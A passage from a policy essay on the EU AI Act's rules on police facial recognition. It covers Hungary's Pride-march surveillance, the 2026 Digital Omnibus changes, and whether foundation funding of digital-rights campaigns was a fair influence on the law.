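An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a man robs a shop at gunpoint in a country where the maximum sentence for armed robbery is ten years. The police know who he is, have his photograph, and expect him to pass through a crowded station.

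Under the Commission's draft, the police could have searched the crowd in real time. Armed robbery was on the draft's list of offences, which came from the rules on the European arrest warrant, and the offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The police would have needed a national law and permission, though in an emergency they could have asked for permission afterwards. The Council's text would also have allowed the search, and it let national law add other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years, so the police might have been able to search for an unarmed robber too.

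The Parliament's text would have prohibited the real-time search, whatever the crime. The final Act allows it because armed robbery is in Annex II and the sentence is over four years, but only after the police have met all the conditions in Article 5. If the man had worked alone and without a weapon, his crime would not be in Annex II, and the police could not search for him this way.

Now suppose the police miss him and want to search last week's recordings from the same cameras. The Commission's and Council's drafts did not specifically require permission for this, though data protection law would still have applied. The Parliament's draft required a judge's permission and allowed such searches only for a short list of serious crimes from the EU treaties, including terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. An ordinary armed robbery is not on that list, so the search would have been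 illegal under the Parliament's draft.

The final Act allows the search, whether or not the robber had a gun, as long as the police get permission, which they can request up to 48 hours later. If the police did not yet know his name and wanted to identify him from the shop's own footage, they would probably not need permission. The rules therefore differ greatly depending on when the police run the search, even though the cameras are the same and the software is much the same.

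### The verdicts

When the Parliament approved the Act, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. EDRi and its allies concluded that the Act did not set the high standard for human rights that EU politicians had promised. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition was even more critical, because the Act did not ban the automated risk assessments of migrants that the coalition had campaigned against.

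Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented the result as a success for the Parliament that would protect workers and citizens. A year later, he told Euronews (2025) that the Act clearly protects demonstrators: "You cannot surveil people peacefully protesting unless they are linked to serious crimes." This is broadly right for real-time RBI, although the exceptions for missing persons and threats do not require a suspect. It overstates the protection against retrospective RBI, where a link to any criminal offence may be enough.

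One side compared the Act with the earlier rules, while the campaigners compared it with a complete ban. Before the Act, a government could allow real-time facial recognition for any offence, subject to the strict necessity test in data protection law. The Act limits the purposes and requires permission for each use, which is an improvement on the earlier rules. But the campaigners had warned that a list of exceptions would give the technology a legal basis. Article 5(5) lets each country decide whether to allow the exceptions, so the effect will depend on how many pass laws allowing them.

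### The bans in force

The eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August that year. On 4 February, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators use them. The overview in *Prohibited practices*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and other networks, follows them closely.

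Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but the ban does not stop it from doing so with customers. The Commission considers the delay long enough for an RBI search to count as retrospective at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. By that standard, a search that identifies marchers while they are still in the street is real-time, even if it takes several minutes.

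Enforcement has been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published about a year after the bans took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described responsibility as widely scattered, with different authorities in the same country sometimes enforcing different bans. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

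### Hungary and the Pride marches

The first serious test came within weeks, when Hungary's parliament changed the law in March 2025 so that the police could ban Pride marches on the grounds that they expose children to homosexuality and gender change. People who attend a banned march risk a fine of up to €500, and the police may use facial recognition to identify anyone suspected of a petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported that organisers can face up to a year in prison.

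If the police use the technology in real time, the case against Hungary is strong. Annex II does not list attending a march, and a €500 fine is far below the threshold of four years in prison. AlgorithmWatch made this argument in a petition to the Commission, and Benifei called the plan illegal and "the first big test". Hungary could not avoid the rule by calling attendance an infraction, since none of the three exceptions covers infractions.

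It is less clear what happens if the police film the march and identify people later. A Commission spokesperson said legality under the Act would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The answer disappointed the campaigners but was a fair account of the law. Article 26(10) did not yet apply in 2025, so the Act had no rule in force against retrospective searches of this kind. Data protection law and the right to free assembly still applied.

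The Budapest police banned that year's Pride, and the city's mayor announced that it would take place as a municipal event (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). It went ahead in June. In September, the police banned another march, in Pécs. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union then asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure, through which it can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, they argued that the new rules would let the police film marchers, identify them automatically in real time and investigate them on the spot.

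EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) brought the appeal to a wider audience, and the American digital rights group EFF criticised the Commission for not answering an earlier request for interim measures. The groups had good evidence of what Hungarian law allowed but less of what the police actually did. ECNL wrote only that the police were "likely to deploy" facial recognition in Pécs. An infringement case under Article 5 would probably depend on how the system works and how quickly it identifies someone.

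### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi and more than 120 other organisations had already warned that the package would be the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The Parliament adopted the part on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later.

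The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the rules on real-time RBI unchanged. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The 2021 statement had not requested this ban, which the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, lists as the ninth prohibited practice.

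The campaigners' main loss was a delay to the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include RBI and many systems for policing and migration. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the police rule on retrospective RBI and the general duty to carry out impact assessments. In the station example, the Act therefore does not yet require the police to ask permission before they search last week's footage.

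Some police forces will have even longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. That deadline is not new, but the postponement means that more systems will count as existing ones. A system counts if the supplier lawfully put at least one unit of the same model into use before December 2027, so a police force that buys that model in 2028 can also wait until 2030.

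The delay also makes the rules for real-time RBI unclear. Article 5 already requires the police to complete an impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 will not apply to these systems until December 2027. The more natural reading is that police who want to use an exception must still make the assessment, since the Omnibus did not change the condition in Article 5, though a government that wanted to skip this step might argue otherwise.

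Other changes were smaller. Organisations can now refer to their data protection assessments, or copy parts of them, instead of repeating the work in a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission had also wanted to end public registration for systems that suppliers consider harmless even though they fall under an Annex III heading. The final text kept registration but dropped the summary of the supplier's reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the supplier's judgement.

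The right to complain took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. A person the police identify at a banned march can now complain under the Act, but the complaint goes to an authority in the country that banned the march.

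## Did the funded campaigns change the law, and was the funding a fair influence?

The campaign probably strengthened the Act, but by less than its supporters say, and it achieved least on police use of facial recognition, its best-known issue. The effect of OSF's money is harder to establish. The money changed the law only if the campaign changed what legislators did, the grants changed what the campaign could do, and other donors would not have replaced OSF's share.

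### What the funders and grantees claim

Guillermo Beltrà, then at OSF and co-chair of the European AI & Society Fund, made the broadest claim. He wrote in the Fund's report on 2023 that without civil society the EU's rules "would have taken a radically different form", referring to European technology policy in general rather than the AI Act specifically. EDRi made a more specific claim in the same report, that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements in the legislation".

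These claims all come from people who gave or received the money. The European AI & Society Fund also used the adoption of grantees' policy recommendations as a measure of its success for 2023 to 2025, which gave grantees a reason to report adoption. The claims may still be right, since campaigners often know which MEP used the coalition's wording and outsiders usually don't. But campaigners can't observe what that MEP would have done without them.

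The groups were gloomier in public. The Fund credited AlgorithmWatch with achieving bans on facial recognition, but AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) found that the final text fell short of the coalition's demands. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) concluded that the Act put the interests of industry, security services and the police first. The two accounts are compatible, because a partial ban can be both an achievement and a disappointment. But someone who read only the reports to donors would think the campaign had gone much better than the campaigners thought it had.

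### From amendment to law

An amendment needs only a willing MEP to propose it, so Access Now's success in having all its amendments tabled shows little more than good contacts. The lead negotiators tabled many of the amendments themselves, which is somewhat stronger evidence of influence because they had to assemble the majority. A year later, the European AI & Society Fund claimed less, saying that the Parliament had "widely adopted" the coalition's positions and that the final text contained them "partially".

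The demand for a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) gained support in the Parliament but did not become law. In 2022, 24 MEPs tabled amendments for a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance. Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* described them as representing 158 members, less than a quarter of the Parliament. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a ban on real-time RBI without exceptions, but its negotiators gave up that position in the trilogue six months later.

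The campaigners' demand for fundamental rights impact assessments was more successful. The Commission had not proposed them, but a narrower version than the campaigners wanted became law. This is some of the better evidence for the campaign's influence, but it isn't conclusive, because data protection law already required a similar assessment and MEPs could have borrowed the idea from there.

### Other pressure for and against a ban

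The Commission's first draft already restricted police use of live facial recognition. Reclaim Your Face called the draft a "direct result" of work by civil society groups such as itself. Some influence is possible, since EDRi was coordinating groups in 2020 and their letters arrived while the Commission was still drafting. But the Commission also held a public consultation that year, and hundreds of companies, research institutes and other organisations responded.

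The campaigners also had influential allies. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban in June 2021. According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Smuha and fellow academics recommended extending the RBI ban to public bodies other than the police and prohibiting live biometric categorisation in public places. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022) cited support in the member states. Germany's coalition government had called for an EU-wide ban, Italy had introduced a moratorium on public facial recognition, and Portugal had dropped a law that would have allowed some biometric surveillance.

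Given these allies, the Parliament might well have voted for a ban even if EDRi and Access Now had employed fewer people. But the allies were not wholly independent of the campaign, which had member groups in Italy and Germany. A government's support may have been a separate cause of the vote, or one of the ways the campaigners brought it about.

Most of the resistance came from governments. According to CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of an American digital rights organisation, the Council's December 2022 position weakened the proposed ban on real-time remote biometric identification and exempted police and migration authorities from some rules for high-risk systems. The Green European Journal reported that France, which wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism, had pressed the Parliament hard to soften its restrictions. MEPs still voted for the ban, but governments could try again to weaken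 it in the trilogue.

### What researchers have found

*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) uses process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to find its causes, to follow fundamental rights protection through the negotiations. The Parliament succeeded overall in adding safeguards, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters so closely tied to national power.

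This fits the campaign's gains and losses. Impact assessments and complaint rights survived in some form, while the police kept their exceptions and governments got their national security exemption. The study is about institutions, so it doesn't show how much of the Parliament's position came from campaigners. It does imply a limit on their influence, because the Parliament could not impose their demands on the Council even if it adopted most of them.

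*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it drafted the Act. The submissions came from businesses, NGOs, research institutes and others based in the EU. All types of organisation supported some mandatory rules. Businesses worried less than the others about the dangers of AI and preferred laxer regulation, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The study measures preferences, not influence. But the consultation took place before the Fund made its first grants, so the Fund did not create the demand for stricter rules.

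*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared submissions to the same consultation with the final Act. Ideas about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the law than broad moral or strategic claims. Lake's explanation is that EU lawmaking filters out ideas that officials can't turn into enforceable duties, whoever proposes them. Lake does not try to establish who influenced whom.

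Lake's filter may help explain why impact assessments survived. It does not explain well why the full ban on real-time RBI was lost, because a full ban would have been simpler to write and enforce than the conditions that replaced it. Palmiotto's account of government resistance explains that loss better.

There is still little research on civil society's part in the Act. Fenner (2026), in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, studied how two very active organisations framed the dangers of AI. She found that established digital rights groups concentrated on fundamental rights, while newer, US-based groups worried about existential and systemic risks. Fenner describes the space for civil society influence in EU governance as "sparse", and expects one of the two views to prevail. The rights groups were therefore competing for attention with other non-profits as well as with industry.

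### The Spanish presidency's roundtable

The clearest documented link between a grant and access to decision-makers involves the Centre for Democracy & Technology (CDT), whose European office is CDT Europe. Late in the negotiations, the European AI & Society Fund gave CDT an "additional grant" to help civil society groups reach the Council. The grant led to a roundtable, hosted by the Spanish presidency, where the groups could put their case directly to the member states.

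This was probably the €40,000 grant to CDT Europe listed in the Fund's 2023 report. It is the only CDT grant on the list, and its description mentions exchanges between civil society and experts from the EU institutions and member states "at a crucial stage of negotiations". The grant ran from November 2022 to October 2023, overlapping with Spain's presidency from July to December 2023. "Additional" could mean that CDT received the money outside the open calls, since the Fund does not list it among the organisations chosen in 2021 or 2022. But the report never connects the roundtable to the €40,000, and "additional" could also refer to a further sum.

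If it was the same grant, OSF's notional 22.5% share was €9,000, a small sum for a meeting with the governments that were blocking the campaigners' main demands. The money got the campaigners a hearing, but there is little sign that it achieved more. The Fund called the roundtable "well-received" but did not name any government that changed its position afterwards, and the Council then got most of what it wanted on policing and national security.

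### A foreign billionaire and European law

Whether the influence was fair would matter even if the campaign had failed. The most common objection is that a rich American should not help shape European law. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary accused Soros of political interference for years. Some attacks on him are antisemitic, but the objection does not depend on who he is. Voters can't remove a donor, and citizens who want the police to use facial recognition may have nobody to pay for a policy office in Brussels.

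OSF's defenders can reply that it had no vote, and that the elected MEPs and national ministers who did rejected the central demand. OSF also signed the 2021 joint statement through its own policy institute, so it did not hide its position. In the Fund, it shared decisions with other foundations, several of them European, and the published accounts show what it paid in 2022 and 2023.

The reply about transparency is only partly convincing. The accounts break down the payments by donor only for those two years. An MEP who saw the 120 names on the joint statement could not tell how many of the organisations shared a funder, which the groups could easily fix by listing their main donors on joint letters.

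The European AI & Society Fund says its grantees draw strength from their "legitimacy in representing the people and communities" that technology affects. This fairly describes the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which have members who share the experience in question. It is less true of expert groups, and the citizens' initiative reached only about 8% of the signatures it needed. Expert groups can still be right about a law, but MEPs should judge them on their arguments and not treat them as the voice of the public.

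Hungary is the most sensitive case. The European AI & Society Fund reported that its new €10,000 Collective Action Fund helped several organisations work together in 2025 on biometric surveillance at the country's Pride marches. A pool that included Soros's money thus supported opposition to a policy of Orbán's government. But the groups were asking the Commission to enforce a law that the EU's governments and Parliament had already adopted, and funding that is easier to defend than funding a campaign to change a law.

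### Who sets the agenda?

A donor can influence a campaign without giving it instructions. If foundations choose groups that already agree with them, those groups will have staff, attend more meetings and write more amendments, while others struggle to be heard. Donors choose the grantees in this case too, and the European AI & Society Fund acknowledges that there are "inherent power imbalances" between funders and grantees.

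The scarcity of grants adds to the donors' power. In 2023, 159 organisations applied for the European AI & Society Fund's small project grants and seven received one. Before designing the programme, the Fund had asked civil society groups what kind of grant they needed, but donors still decided who got the money. The Fund also worried that some grantees might feel obliged to attend training sessions because a funder was organising them.

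The counterargument is that the donors did not invent this agenda. EDRi was working on the Act before its first grant from the Fund. The money was already there in April 2021, but the coalition's demands became stricter between then and November. Core support also lets an organisation choose its own priorities, at least in principle. This answers the charge that the donors dictated the campaign's positions, but leaves open whether they decided which positions had professional advocates. An earlier version of Fenner's study lists financial factors among the reasons civil society groups emphasised different risks.

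Moves between foundations and campaign groups could make the problem worse. Someone who goes from a grantee to a funder may favour former colleagues, and a campaigner who hopes for a job at a foundation may be slow to criticise it. Beltrà moved between two donors, from OSF to Luminate, and remained co-chair of the Fund's steering committee. Such moves aren't improper in themselves, because few people know this field well and foundations need their expertise. The sensible protection is for people with ties to an applicant to stay out of the decision, and for the Fund to publish when they do.

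### The industry lobby

The Fund usually answers worries about its influence by saying that industry spends far more. Its 2023 report put the technology industry's lobbying in Brussels at €113m a year. The figure has since risen to €151m, from €97m in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated these totals from companies' declarations in the EU's transparency register. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) reports that Meta spent the most, at €10m. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

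Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73m for 2026, but this does not mean that spending has fallen. The figure comes from a different report on lobbying across many industries and counts only large technology companies.

The Fund paid out €1.8m in grants in 2023, which is 1.6% of the industry's €113m lobbying total. The comparison is rough because the industry's total covers lobbying on every EU digital law, while the Fund's grants also paid for work outside Brussels, and the campaigners had other income. Even so, these problems are too small to reverse the difference.

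Access was unequal too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that in 2023, corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act and 86% of those held by high-level Commission officials. It later counted all the Commission's meetings on AI that year and found a corporate share of 78%. These figures come from a campaign group, and a count of meetings doesn't show what anyone achieved in them.

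Spending isn't a reliable measure of influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argued that two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales" on the rules for general-purpose AI because they had privileged access to their governments. That access may have had more influence than Meta's €10m. By the same reasoning, the campaigners' small budget doesn't prove that they had little influence.

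The comparison with industry is also weakest on police use of RBI, the campaign's main subject. Companies did lobby against limits on emotion recognition, but the campaigners' most effective opponents on police RBI were governments, which answer to voters. Citing Meta's budget does not answer someone who thinks elected ministers should decide how the police search for suspects. The better answer is that the police and interior ministries already had a direct route into the Council, unlike the people whose faces they wanted to scan.

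### Dependence and political pressure

The Fund's own research in 2023 found that work on AI and society was short of money and depended heavily on a few funders. Scott (2026), in *EU's Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society*, reports that a wider group, which includes fact-checkers and internet governance organisations, has combined annual budgets of about €144m. Almost 60% of that money comes from the US government or American philanthropy, and 12% from EU institutions.

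This dependence is a problem for the groups as well as for their critics. OSF decided in 2023 to end large parts of its EU work, which showed how quickly a major donor can change course. American politics is now a further risk. In August 2025, President Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros and his son Alexander, and the Justice Department later told several prosecutors' offices to plan investigations of OSF. OSF rejected the accusations. A successful case against OSF could leave European organisations without one of their donors, whatever the merits of their own work.

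Public money would reduce the dependence on American donors, but in 2025 centre-right members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its policies. The Parliament set up a working group to examine EU grants to NGOs. The members' concern is reasonable, because a government that funds its own supporters can make a policy look more popular than it is. Having an independent body award the grants, with no conditions on what recipients campaign for, would largely address it.

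EU governments are nevertheless considering less public money. In October 2026 the Irish presidency of the Council proposed that the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 include €5.3bn for AgoraEU, the planned programme for culture, media and civil society. The Commission had proposed €7.6bn, and a draft from the Parliament had proposed €10.7bn. According to Scott, many national policymakers are reluctant to fund groups that may campaign against government policies. The EU wants to settle the budget by the end of 2026, but negotiations could continue well into 2027.
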